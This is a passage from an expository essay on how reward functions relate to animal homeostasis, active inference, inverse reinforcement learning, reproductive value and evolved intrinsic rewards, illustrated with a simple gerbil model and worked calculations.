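| Slightly hungry (4 units below) | 16 | 4 | +12 |
| Sated (at the setpoint) | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| Hungry and also thirsty (10 units below on each) | 141 | 119 | about +23 |

Under this formula, the same seed is a large reward for a hungry gerbil and a punishment for a full one. Thirst makes food less rewarding, which fits evidence that animals' needs compete with each other. The formula also makes a hungry gerbil cautious. One certain seed gives it a reward of 36, but a 50% chance of two seeds gives an average of only 32, since two seeds give a reward of 100 − 36 = 64.

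The battery-powered agent that Yoshida built in 2016 received a penalty at every step it spent away from its setpoint. Keramati and Gutkin's gerbil receives a reward for moving closer. They prove that the two aims lead to the same behaviour as long as the animal discounts the future. If D₀ is the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives after each step, a little algebra gives:

return = D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

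The animal can't change D₀, so it gets the highest return by keeping its future drives as low as possible. Without discounting, the drives between the start and the end cancel out, so a gerbil that nearly starved and then recovered would collect the same total as one that had been comfortable throughout. Keramati and Gutkin offer this as a reason animals discount at all.

Combining drives with learning also explains why animals act before they have any need, which Hull's theory couldn't explain. In one experiment, animals received a cue and then an injection of alcohol each day. The alcohol lowered their body temperature at first, but over eight days the drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animal learned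 to do the same, because warming up early reduced its total deviation from the setpoint.

The theory also offers an answer to how an inexperienced animal can avoid fatal states without visiting them. In another simulation, an agent started 30 units from its setpoint, without knowing which direction was better, and moved one unit with each action. In a million trials it never went more than 40 units from the setpoint. A long run of wrong steps is unlikely by chance, and the punishment for each wrong step makes the agent less likely to repeat it when it returns to the same point. This could work for hunger or cold, which build up gradually, but it wouldn't help a gerbil avoid jackals, because the gerbil can be in perfect internal balance a second before one catches it.

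Food takes time to digest, but dopamine neurons respond to unexpected food immediately. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates the benefit of food from its taste and smell. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals pecked a key to get water. The animals learned to peck when the water came by mouth, but not when a tube delivered the same amount directly to the stomach, even though that water also quenched their thirst. Artificial sweetener is the opposite case, since it tastes rewarding but supplies no energy. So even if reward is about returning to a setpoint, the animal learns from a prediction of that return, and the prediction can be wrong.

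Other cases are harder to explain as a return to a setpoint. To explain why people keep eating very palatable food when they are full, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus for palatability that doesn't depend on any drive. Belikov mentions bumblebees that roll small balls with no external reward, and it isn't obvious which bodily quantity this brings closer to its setpoint. In *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) accept that an animal may also need rewards for curiosity, which they regard as complementary to homeostatic rewards. This is reasonable, but it makes return to a setpoint one source of reward among several.

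### Where the setpoints come from

Yoshida and colleagues complain that standard reinforcement learning leaves the reward to whoever designs the model. A critic can make a similar complaint about setpoints, because the formula explains why a seed is worth 36 to a hungry gerbil only after someone has specified the gerbil's setpoint and the shape of its drive. Keramati and Gutkin answer that evolution determines both.

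Hamidi and Deacon argue that this explanation is incomplete, because reward depends on setpoints, setpoints depend on evolution, and evolution requires things that already maintain and copy themselves. They think the explanation has to end in thermodynamics, with the first systems that could hold themselves together. Their model for such a system is a pair of chemical processes. In one, molecules speed up each other's production, and in the other, molecules assemble into a container. Each process alone would exhaust itself, but together they can keep each other going and repair damage. They acknowledge that they haven't shown how to get from this model to anything that happens in a brain.

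The regress is a good objection to the claim that homeostasis fully explains where goals come from, but it doesn't show that gerbils lack a reward signal. We can know that a thermostat compares the room's temperature with a target of 20°C without knowing who chose the target, and we can know that a gerbil has a setpoint for blood sugar without knowing where the setpoint came from. Natural selection also explains the setpoints at least in outline, since gerbils with badly wrong ones would have tended to die young.

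The problem is more serious for setpoints that people acquire during life. Juechems and Summerfield propose that humans form new setpoints for things like financial stability, moral worth and professional status, and find it rewarding to get closer to them. De Font-Reaulx objects that acquiring a goal looks like a kind of learning, and learning already needs something to aim at. This is Batali and Grundy's regress, and it suggests that learned goals must originate in something innate.

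### Acting to stay in expected states

Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, propose to do without "reward, value or utility". They begin with the observation that any organism can exist only in a limited range of states. A fish belongs in water, and a fish that spends much time elsewhere will soon stop being a fish. An organism must therefore avoid states that are improbable for its kind. The measure of improbability is *surprise*:

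surprise = −ln p(state)

A state with 90% probability has a surprise of about 0.1, and one with 0.1% probability has a surprise of about 6.9. An animal can't calculate surprise directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. It can calculate *free energy*, which is surprise plus a measure of how wrong its beliefs about those causes are. That measure is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprise, and keeping free energy low keeps surprise low.

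An animal can lower its free energy by changing its beliefs to fit its sensations, which is perception, or by acting so that its sensations fit its beliefs. Friston and colleagues built a simulated agent that "expected" to travel along an endlessly looping path. Without action, it would have come to rest. But the agent moved to make its expectation true and resisted when an outside force pushed it, even though it received no reward.

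The standard objection to the idea that animals minimize surprise is that such an animal should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Friston and colleagues reply that animals do something like this when they go to bed, but that it can't last, because the animal would soon be thirsty and low on blood sugar, and those states are surprising. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, still counts the dark room as a problem, and is unsure whether evolution explains why we leave it. The reply works only if the animal expects to be well fed and watered, and keeps expecting it even while starving. If it predicted its future from its recent experience, a starving animal would expect to stay hungry. So the "expectation" has to be something like a setpoint, and the animal probably has to inherit it.

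Keramati and Gutkin show that if the probability of finding an animal in state H is proportional to e^(−D(H)), its surprise equals its drive, D(H), apart from a constant. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, reach a similar conclusion about artificial agents that work on free-energy principles. Someone has to give such an agent a preference distribution over states, which they say "effectively corresponds to the design of a reward function". For example, if a gerbil's preference distribution gives 80% to being fed and 20% to being hungry, being fed can be treated as having a reward ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, higher than being hungry.

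Torresan and colleagues tested agents with different preferences on a three-by-three grid, where they had to get from one corner to the opposite one. Agents with a strong preference for a particular square at each step of the route reached the goal most often, but learned less about the rest of the grid. Those with preferences only about the final goal made more mistakes but eventually found all six shortest routes. Engineers face much the same choice when they decide whether to reward a learner for intermediate steps. Friston and colleagues solved a test problem called the "mountain car" without reward, but the agent's goal still had to come from somewhere. The car's engine is too weak to drive straight up a hill, so it has to back away first to gain speed. *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* describes an agent that solves this problem without learning any values, but only once it has a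 cost function.

The two kinds of agent still differ in how they use what they are given. A simple reward learner tries something, receives a number and changes its behaviour. A free-energy agent can use its preferences before it acts, by comparing the states it prefers with the states each plan would probably lead to. It learns from experience where its actions lead, and it gives extra weight to plans that would reduce its uncertainty. Its preferences serve as a reward function, but it may have no reward signal in the strict sense, because no score arrives after each step to change what it does next.

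### Preferences without a reward

Belikov argues that nature defines no reward function and that evolution must have produced preferences. Much of this is compatible with the idea of an internal critic. Singh and colleagues agree that the savannah provides no rewards and that evolution built whatever does the evaluating. Belikov calls a reward "intrinsic" if an agent can compute it from what it observes during its own life, which would include a signal based on hunger.

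The two positions lead to different conclusions if animals have preferences that no reward function could represent. Hamidi and Deacon draw on a theorem, published by Bowling and colleagues in 2023, that gives five conditions preferences must meet before a reward function can represent them. One is completeness, meaning that the agent can compare any two outcomes. Another is independence. Roughly, if the agent prefers A to B, it should also prefer a gamble with some chance of A over the same gamble with B in place of A.

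Hamidi and Deacon think that limits on survival can break the independence condition. Suppose the gerbil wants as much food as possible but will accept an average risk of death of at most 1% per evening, and an evening of foraging carries a 2% risk. Its best policy is to toss a fair coin each evening to decide whether to forage. No single reward function makes this policy better than all the others. If the food is worth more than the penalty for the risk, the gerbil should forage every evening, and if the food is worth less, the gerbil should never forage. If the two are equal, all policies are equally good.

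The mathematics is sound, but it isn't clear that animals have goals of this form. A gerbil that accepts a risk of 1.1% in return for many more young could leave more descendants than one that keeps to 1%, so it isn't obvious why selection would favour an absolute limit. Some bodily limits are absolute. Keramati and Gutkin note that an organism can't recover once its temperature passes 45°C. But an animal usually chooses between different chances of crossing such a limit, and a large enough penalty for crossing it can often account for those choices.

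### Disagreements about brains and about words

Some of these disputes would remain even if we knew everything about the gerbil's brain. No experiment could show whether the gerbil's stomach is part of its environment, because that depends on where the modeller sets the boundary of the learner. Whether to call an inherited preference a reward function is also largely a choice of words. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the label may matter less than how the agent uses the signal.

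Other disputes are about facts, and experiments could help to settle them:

- **Does the brain combine its evaluations into one number?** The varied dopamine errors that Hamidi and Deacon cite suggest that it may not, at least at that stage. The brain could still combine them later, when it chooses an action.
- **Can too much of a good thing be a punishment?** In some older models, the reward from food simply increases with the amount. Keramati and Gutkin predict that for a slightly hungry animal, the reward rises with the size of the meal, then falls, and eventually becomes negative.
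- **Is preparing for a future need always a reflex?** Keramati and Gutkin predict that an animal can learn to press a lever for warmth when a cue signals that cold is coming. On a rival theory, such preparation consists only of reflexes like shivering.
- **Do animals learn fixed values for things?** Juechems and Summerfield report that animals approach food faster or slower as soon as their hunger changes, whatever their earlier training. This counts against a learner that stores one value for food and ignores its own body. A learner that takes its hunger into account could behave this way, and so could a free-energy agent.

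*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* uses Keramati and Gutkin's approach to account for dopamine responses that depend on both the taste of sodium and whether the animal needs it. Evidence like this makes it likely that animals have internal signals that reflect their needs and change their later behaviour. The evidence that a single quantity r underlies those signals is much weaker.

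It is also unclear what would make a reward signal the "true" one. De Font-Reaulx points out that standard reinforcement learning uses reward both to teach the learner and to define what the learner is trying to achieve. In animals, different things may serve these two purposes. If the signal itself were the goal, the best possible life would consist of pressing a button that produced it. De Font-Reaulx notes that people regard such behaviour as a disorder and can sometimes resist it. Someone who wants a donut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, before any new reward signal has arrived.

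de Font-Reaulx therefore proposes that reward signals are evidence about value, much as signals from the retina are evidence about distance. If the signals are right on average, a learner that uses them in the ordinary way will, under standard assumptions, end up with accurate estimates of what is good for it. If they are wrong in a consistent direction, more experience won't correct the error. An animal whose goal was healthy eating, but whose reward signal responded to sugar, would never learn to eat well from that signal alone.

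## Can an observer work out an organism's reward function from outside?

An ecologist can't easily see inside a gerbil's brain, but she can watch the gerbil and look for a reward function that its behaviour would maximise. She learns something from this only if at least one reward function fits the behaviour and most others don't.

### Which goals a reward can represent

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what has to be true of a goal for this to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles on histories. A reward function can represent these preferences if and only if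 they meet the five conditions that Hamidi and Deacon draw on. Two of these are completeness, the ability to compare any two options, and independence, which the gerbil with a fixed limit on risk violated. The other three are:

- **Transitivity.** If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
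- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same experience in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor can depend on the experience but not on the histories.

All except temporal γ-indifference are the classic conditions of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which guarantee that each whole history can be scored with a number. Temporal γ-indifference allows that score to be split into a reward for each step, discounted by γ.

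Suppose a gerbil prefers a safe evening with a seed to a safe evening without one, and prefers either to death. Continuity then requires some risk of death at which the gerbil is indifferent between going out for the seed and staying at home. If safety had absolute priority, the gerbil would refuse the seed at any risk, however small. No reward function could represent that preference, because however large the penalty for death, a small enough risk of it would reduce expected reward by less than the seed adds. But such a gerbil would never leave its burrow. Any gerbil that forages near jackals accepts some risk, so continuity is probably not the condition that real animals break.

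Hamidi and Deacon argue that evolution violates completeness because organisms in different niches, such as grass and grasshoppers, have no common ranking. This seems to confuse a ranking across organisms with the preferences of a single agent. Completeness concerns only the latter, so a grasshopper can have complete preferences without ranking itself against grass.

A more familiar objection is that people's choices often violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour used to pursue it, so a person can have a coherent goal and pursue it badly. This reply is less helpful to ecologists, because they can observe only the behaviour.

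### Goals that depend on the past

Reward functions in reinforcement learning are usually *Markov*, meaning they depend only on the current step. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that some tasks have no Markov reward function. One is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the agent can choose any of the four directions but must then keep to the one it chose.

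A smaller case, adapted from another of their examples, shows why. A gerbil alternates between two bushes, and at each one it can search the left side or the right. Its goal is to search opposite sides at the two bushes, so left-right and right-left are good, and left-left and right-right are bad. Suppose we give a reward of 1 for left at the first bush and 1 for right at the second. Left-right then scores 2, but right-left scores 0, which is worse than the 1 for left-left. Other numbers don't help, because each pair of policies uses every reward once, so the two good scores always add up to the same total as the two bad ones. The good policies therefore can't both score higher than the bad ones.

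Whether a reward function can explain a gerbil's behavior depends partly on what an ecologist counts as the gerbil's situation. If the situation includes a memory of which side the gerbil searched last, a reward of 1 for switching sides can explain why it alternates. Or suppose the gerbil eats at a bush on Monday but ignores the same bush on Tuesday. If the ecologist records only its location, she has to conclude that it doesn't care whether it eats there. If she also records its hunger, she may find a much better explanation.

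It is easy to find a reward function that explains a single pattern of behaviour. If the gerbil gets 1 for whatever it actually does in each situation and 0 for anything else, its behaviour maximises reward. The same method works for a compass needle that turns north. But a reward function like this only restates a list of the gerbil's actions. Researchers use *inverse reinforcement learning* to look for a more informative one. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell were interested in it partly because a reward function is often much shorter than a full description of the behaviour it explains.

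### Many rewards for the same behaviour

Ng and Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), and one of their aims was to find the reward function that a natural system is optimising. Suppose the ecologist sees the gerbil cross open ground for a seed when this takes three exposed steps, but refuse when it takes five. Let s be the reward for a seed and c the cost of each exposed step, and ignore discounting. If the gerbil is behaving optimally, then:

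3c ≤ s ≤ 5c

Ng and Russell proved that a policy is optimal for a reward function exactly when the function satisfies a set of linear inequalities, which require each action the animal takes to be at least as good as the alternatives.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three reasons why the answer isn't unique, and all three apply to the gerbil. Setting s and c both to zero satisfies the inequalities, because any behaviour is optimal for an animal whose reward is constant. Setting s = 4 and c = 1 predicts the same behaviour as s = 400 and c = 100, because only the units differ. And even with c fixed at 1, a seed could be worth 3.5 or 4.5, since both values satisfy the inequalities.

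The ecologist can address the last of these by putting a seed four steps away. If the gerbil goes for it, s is at least 4c, and she can test a distance between four and five next. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can build any environment needs only a few such tests to determine the reward function, apart from its units and an added constant. She can never rule out that the animal is indifferent to everything and behaved this way by chance, but few people would take that seriously after a hundred consistent choices.

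The proof assumes that the animal behaves optimally in every environment, but a real gerbil would need time to learn each new layout. It also assumes that the experimenter knows what the animal knows. A gerbil that stays at home because it wrongly believes a jackal is outside looks just like one that doesn't much like seeds. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of similar methods for human travel, warns that when the observer leaves something out, the inferred reward can include the effects of people's beliefs and constraints.

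Studies of real animals deal with the ambiguity by limiting the possible answers in advance. *MA-UITD* (2026) analyses pairs of mice that had to go to the same place to get a reward. Over training, one mouse in each pair became a leader and the other a follower. *MA-UITD* calls the inference problem "severely underconstrained" without prior knowledge, so it lets each mouse's inferred reward depend only on its own position, its partner's position and the distance between them. The followers' inferred reward rose strongly when their partner was close, while the leaders' changed much less. This is good evidence that leaders and followers behaved differently, but weaker evidence that followers find company rewarding, since a follower might stay close only because the leader tends to go where the reward is.

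Inferred rewards may also fail to carry over to new circumstances. Bailey points out that the method can't infer rewards for situations in which nobody has seen the animal, and such situations keep arising in an open environment.

### Reproductive value

Behavioural ecologists usually work in the other direction. They start from births and deaths, calculate which behaviour would leave the most descendants, and compare the result with what animals do. McNamara, Houston and Collins explain in *Optimality models in behavioural biology* that *reproductive value* is a common currency for comparing actions. For example, if an animal has to choose between gaining fat and avoiding a predator, reproductive value measures both by their effect on future reproduction.

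The idea of reproductive value comes from the statistician Ronald Fisher, who asked how much people of a given age will contribute, on average, to the ancestry of future generations. *A Model of the Effect of Uncertainty on the C elegans L2/L2d Decision*, which applies the idea to roundworms, counts descendants in the distant future rather than children, because a worm's children may differ in age, condition and access to food. *A mate to die for?*, a model of cannibalistic spiders, uses a simpler definition, the expected number of future offspring.

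With the simpler definition, we can work out the reproductive value of a very simple gerbil. It is always either fed, hungry or dead:

- A fed gerbil leaves 0.2 offspring in the current step. At the next step it is hungry with probability 0.9 and dead with probability 0.1.
- A hungry gerbil leaves no offspring. At the next step it is fed with probability 0.5, still hungry with probability 0.4 and dead with probability 0.1.

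The reproductive value of each state is the offspring the gerbil leaves now plus the average reproductive value of the state it will be in next. Death has a value of zero, so:

V(fed) = 0.2 + 0.9 × V(hungry)

V(hungry) = 0.5 × V(fed) + 0.4 × V(hungry)

The second equation gives V(hungry) = (5/6) × V(fed). Putting this into the first gives V(fed) = 0.2 + 0.75 × V(fed), so V(fed) = 0.8 and V(hungry) = 0.667. A meal that turns a hungry gerbil into a fed one is therefore worth 0.8 − 0.667 = 0.133 offspring.

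From this we can also work out how much danger the gerbil should accept for a meal. *An adaptive response to uncertainty can lead to weight gain during dieting attempts* measures an animal's urge to store fat by the highest extra risk of death it would accept to become fatter. For the gerbil, a guaranteed meal with a risk of death μ is worth (1 − μ) × 0.8, which equals 0.667 when μ is about 16.7%. A hungry gerbil should therefore take a meal with a 10% risk of death and refuse one with a 20% risk.

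The value of a meal depends on the rest of the gerbil's life. In the last step of its final breeding season, being fed is worth 0.2 and being hungry is worth 0, so the same meal is worth 0.2. This is why models with a fixed end, like the spider model, start at the last step and work backwards.

Starting from offspring removes some of the ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning, because one offspring is a natural unit and death is a natural zero. The zero matters because adding a constant to every reward can change an agent's choices if the constant stops at death, as AIXI's case showed. Suppose we give the gerbil an extra reward of 1 for each step it is alive. It faces a 10% risk of death per step in either state, so it can expect ten living steps, and the values of the two states become 10.8 and 10.667. It should now refuse any meal that carries a risk of death above about 1.2%.

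Teichmann, Alonso and Broom, in *A Reward-driven Model of Darwinian Fitness*, estimate the worth of prey by assuming that a predator and its prey have reached a stable balance, in which the predator takes in as much energy as it uses. If a predator uses 100 units of energy a day and catches 20 prey, for example, each must supply 5 units on average. The estimate rises when prey are rare, toxic or slow to handle. The method needs no assumption about what the predator is trying to do, but it doesn't work for populations that are growing, shrinking or cycling widely, and it gives a nutritional value rather than a number of offspring.

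### Three reward functions for one gerbil

Even after we fix the unit and the zero, the simple gerbil's behaviour doesn't determine its reward function. We could reward it for offspring, for meals, or for changes in its reproductive value:

| What happens in the step | Reward for offspring | Reward for meals | Reward for changes in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry gerbil gets a meal | 0 | 0.2 | 0.133 |
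| Hungry gerbil stays hungry | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hungry gerbil dies | 0 | 0 | −0.667 |
| Fed gerbil becomes hungry | 0.2 | 0 | 0.067 |
| Fed gerbil dies | 0.2 | 0 | −0.6 |

A hungry gerbil that finds a meal, becomes hungry again and then dies receives a total reward of 0.2 under both the first and second reward functions, and 0.133 + 0.067 − 0.667 = −0.467 under the third. Every life that starts hungry has a total 0.667 lower under the third function than under the first. Since the gerbil can't change the state it starts in, the same choices are best under all three functions.

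This is an example of *potential shaping*. Choose any number Φ for each state, with zero for death, and change the reward for moving from state s to state s′ as follows:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole life, the animal gains Φ on entering each state and loses it on leaving, so everything cancels except the Φ of its first state. (The table has no discounting, so γ is 1. Setting Φ to 0.2 for fed and 0 for hungry gives the reward for meals, and setting Φ to the reproductive values gives the reward for changes in value.) *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) notes that potential shaping preserves the best policies in every environment, and shows that even unlimited data on an expert's behaviour leaves the reward function partly undetermined. Amin and Singh avoid most of this ambiguity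 in their experiments only because they assume that the reward depends solely on the state the animal arrives in.

The ecologist can't learn from the gerbil's choices whether it experiences death as a punishment. The third reward function has a large penalty for dying and the other two have none, but a gerbil with any of the three would be equally careful around jackals.

### Rewards that the animal never computes

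Gerbils don't solve equations for their reproductive value, and biologists don't suppose that they do. *Trust your gut* describes the usual assumption as a gamble that animals will behave *as though* they could do the calculations. According to the paper, most animals probably couldn't do them without implausibly large brains, and selection may favour a rule of thumb that needs less computation but is slightly less accurate. For instance, an animal might use its own fat reserves as a clue to how much food is around. Rands (2011), in *Approximating Optimal Behavioural Strategies Down to Rules-of-Thumb*, compared the complicated optimal strategy for two animals foraging together with a simulated pair that followed a much simpler rule.

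There is still a case for calling reproductive value the gerbil's reward. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, argue that a reward number such as 7 gets its meaning only from the preferences it represents. On this view, the three columns of the table are three ways of writing the same goal, much as "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" describe the same event. If the gerbil's choices maximise its expected offspring, it would be a mistake to ask which column is the real one. *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging* offers some support from population genetics, finding that, under certain assumptions, we can treat individuals as agents that maximise their expected reproductive value.

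The columns differ a great deal in the strict sense of reward, though, because a gerbil can learn from meals long before it has its first litter. Abel and colleagues leave out this difference in learning when they ask which tasks a reward can express. Inverse reinforcement learning usually leaves it out too, because it starts from behaviour the animal has already learned. An ecologist who watched young gerbils learn could get evidence about their reward signals that skilled adults could not provide.

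She could also make seeds more common, so that a hungry gerbil finds a meal with probability 0.8, stays hungry with probability 0.1 and dies with probability 0.1. The reproductive values then rise to 1 for a fed gerbil and 0.889 for a hungry one, and the greatest risk worth taking for a meal falls from 16.7% to 11.1%. If the gerbils become more cautious within days, they may be tracking something close to reproductive value, although a rule based on their fat reserves could have a similar effect. A better test is a change that the gerbils can't sense. If she treats the seeds with a tasteless contraceptive, a fed gerbil leaves no offspring, so a meal has no reproductive value. The gerbil will presumably go on eating, and its reward in the strict sense is whatever signal makes it keep returning to the seeds.

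## Why would evolution build in intermediate rewards instead of fitness itself?

A reward for meals and a reward for offspring can favour exactly the same choices in a gerbil that has finished learning, but a young gerbil may learn much faster from one than from the other. Fitness depends on the gerbil's whole life, including the time it spends learning, so selection can favour one reward over the other even if both would eventually produce the same skilled adult. In 2009, Singh and colleagues used this idea to define the best reward function for a given learner, and tested it in simulations. A year later, Singh, Lewis and colleagues extended this work in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* to learners that can't observe everything they need to know.

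### The optimal reward

The definition starts with a learner, A, which includes its learning algorithm, memory and senses. R is the set of reward functions that the learner could have. P gives the probability of each world it might be born into, and the fitness function F gives a score to a complete life, h. The optimal reward function is:

r* = the r in R with the highest average F(h)

The average runs over worlds drawn from P and over the lives that A could have in each world while learning from r. Finding r* takes two searches, one nested inside the other:

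1. Choose a reward function from R.
2. Draw a world from P and put a newborn learner in it.
3. Let the learner search for a good policy, using only the chosen reward, until its life ends.
4. Score that life with F, repeat steps 2 and 3 in many worlds, and take the average.
5. Go back to step 1 with another reward function, and keep whichever has the highest average.

Each learner has to find out where the water is, as the gerbil does with seeds, but the outer search can make drinking rewarding if drinking helps in every world.

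R has to include a *fitness-based reward*, which adds up to F over a lifetime. If F is the number of offspring, for instance, this reward is 1 for each birth and 0 otherwise. By definition, the optimal reward can therefore never do worse than the fitness-based one. The simulations had to show whether it does better, and by how much.

### The hungry-thirsty world

The world in the 2009 experiment is a grid of six squares by six, which walls divide into four rooms with gaps between them. One corner always has food and another always has water. Their positions differ from life to life but stay fixed within a life. At each step, the agent can move, eat or drink:

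- Eating works only at the food, and only if the agent isn't thirsty. The agent is then free of hunger for one step, and its fitness rises by 1.
- Drinking works only at the water. Thirst then returns with probability 0.1 at each later step.

Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but an agent that stays beside the food soon becomes thirsty and can't eat, so it has to travel back and forth between food and water. Neighbouring corners are at least five moves apart. About 40% of the time, the agent is thirsty again before it finishes even a five-move trip.

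Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and thirst. Agents learned by Q-learning and lived for 75,000 steps. This was the best reward function:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Agents are hungry almost all the time, so the top row matters most. It amounts to a thirst penalty of 0.04 per step. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalized thirst, and fitness peaked when the penalty was 0.04. Some other reward functions kept agents free of thirst for far more of their lives, but those agents didn't eat often enough.

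Without this penalty for thirst, the agent would eventually learn that water matters, but slowly, because Q-learning passes credit back one step at a time. Suppose an agent drinks, walks five squares and eats, always by the same route, and that only eating has a reward. The first trip raises its estimate for eating. The second raises its estimate for the last move before eating, and so on, so drinking gets no credit until the seventh trip. With a learning rate of 0.1 and all estimates starting at zero, that first credit is about a ten-millionth of the reward for the meal. With the penalty, even the first drink changes the agent's reward.

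Negative rewards for hunger have a separate benefit, which is that they encourage exploration. The agent's estimates of its actions' value start close to zero, so if every hungry step brings a negative reward, the actions it has tried soon look worse than the ones it hasn't. This is probably why a fitness-based reward that gave 0 for hungry steps did very poorly, while the best fitness-based reward gave them a negative value. Comparing the winner with the best fitness-based reward is therefore fairer, because it removes much of this advantage and leaves the effect of thirst.

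### Evolving the reward as a program

Trying every reward function becomes impractical when a reward can depend on more than a few things. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, instead used genetic programming in the same world. This method takes a population of small programs that each calculate a reward and puts them through repeated rounds of testing, selection and random change. Niekum scored each program by the fitness of agents that learned from it.

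When the programs could use only hunger and thirst, the best one beat the winner of the exhaustive search because it could use numbers that the earlier search had skipped. Programs that could also use the agent's position lagged behind for about ten generations and then did slightly better. Niekum also added two or four useless inputs, random whole numbers from 0 to 4, which slowed progress relatively little. So the search could discover that thirst matters and the random numbers don't, although Niekum had to supply thirst as an input.

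Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) write in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* that searching for reward functions might be especially useful when the world varies from one life to the next, when it changes during a life, or when lives are short. In a note on the paper, the bibliographer W. Langdon describes the gain as slight but statistically significant in an unchanging world, and larger when the world changes or lives are short.

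A faster method than exhaustive search is to calculate how a small change in each reward would have altered an agent's fitness, and then adjust the rewards to increase fitness. Dabney and Barto (2010), in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, did this in the hungry-thirsty world, starting from random negative rewards. After more than 100 lives, which took minutes to simulate, they had a reward function almost as good as the one found by exhaustive search.

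Dabney and Barto also tested using the value of each situation as the reward, assuming those values were already known. In a simple world with one goal, this did no better than random negative rewards. The agent found a loop of squares with positive rewards and spent much of its time on one square that wasn't the goal. A reward based on *changes* in value, a form of potential shaping, worked well because its gains and losses cancel out in a loop. An animal that found it rewarding simply to be close to food might similarly stay near the food without eating it, and starve.

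### Playing with boxes

Another experiment used the same grid, but with boxes in two of the corners. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the agent must eat in the next step, while the box is half-open, or the food escapes. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 per step. Each meal adds 1 to fitness. Singh and colleagues searched 54,000 reward functions that could depend on hunger and on the state of both boxes.

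In one version, agents lived for 20,000 steps but the boxes were empty for the first 10,000, so no reward function could raise fitness in that time. The best reward function gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half-open and −0.05 otherwise, so agents kept opening empty boxes. When food appeared, they started eating at close to their full rate, while agents with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn that opening boxes led to food. Singh and colleagues compare the empty period to a childhood in which an animal can play.

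In the other version, agents lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always contained food. The best reward function gave a hungry agent 0.1 or 0.2 for a half-open box, and 0.3 or 0.7 for having eaten. Agents with this reward learned to run between the boxes and eat from both, while those with the best fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box for it to close. Running was better because it took fewer than ten steps on average, while a box took ten to close. The researchers had picked the closing probability to make this true, so the experiment shows that a reward for opening boxes *can* evolve to be useful, but not how common such worlds are.

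### Searching for worms

The gap was largest in a smaller world with three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and the agent sees it only when standing on the same square. After the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two.

This agent doesn't use Q-learning. It builds a model of the world by counting what has followed each action in each situation, and then plans with the model as far ahead as necessary. Its reward has two parts:

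r = β₁ × (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the agent last took this action in this situation. The second part is 0 if it did so one step ago, 0.5 if it did so two steps ago, and 0.99 if it did so 100 steps ago. It is therefore a reward for doing something the agent hasn't done lately. Singh and colleagues searched for the best weights, β₁ and β₂, and averaged the results over 200 sampled worlds:

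| Reward | β₁ (eating) | β₂ (novelty) | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the agent acts at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The best reward led to about 376 times as many worms eaten as the fitness-based reward, even though fitness was simply the number of worms eaten. An agent with the fitness-based reward did far worse than one that wandered at random. Its model treats the agent's observations as a full description of the world, so it keeps predicting worms where the agent has already found one. The next worm never appears where the agent ate the last one, so an agent that keeps returning there can wait forever. The reward for novelty prevents this by leading the agent to search the corridors one after another.

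The agent was already following the best policy according to its model, so it needed a reward that made a different policy best. Potential shaping couldn't have provided one, because it doesn't change which policy is best.

### Removing the learner's limits

If the gap comes from the learner's limits, it should close for a learner without limits. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this in the corridor world, this time with the worm always visible, by varying how many steps ahead the agent could plan. When the worm is six steps away, an agent that plans only three steps ahead finds no food in any of its plans, so with a fitness-based reward it chooses at random.

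The agent never needs to plan more than eight steps ahead here. When it planned at least that far, the fitness-based reward led to the best possible behaviour. With no planning, the agent acted at random whatever its reward was. At depths in between, adding a reward for novelty helped a great deal, sometimes at least as much as planning two more steps ahead.

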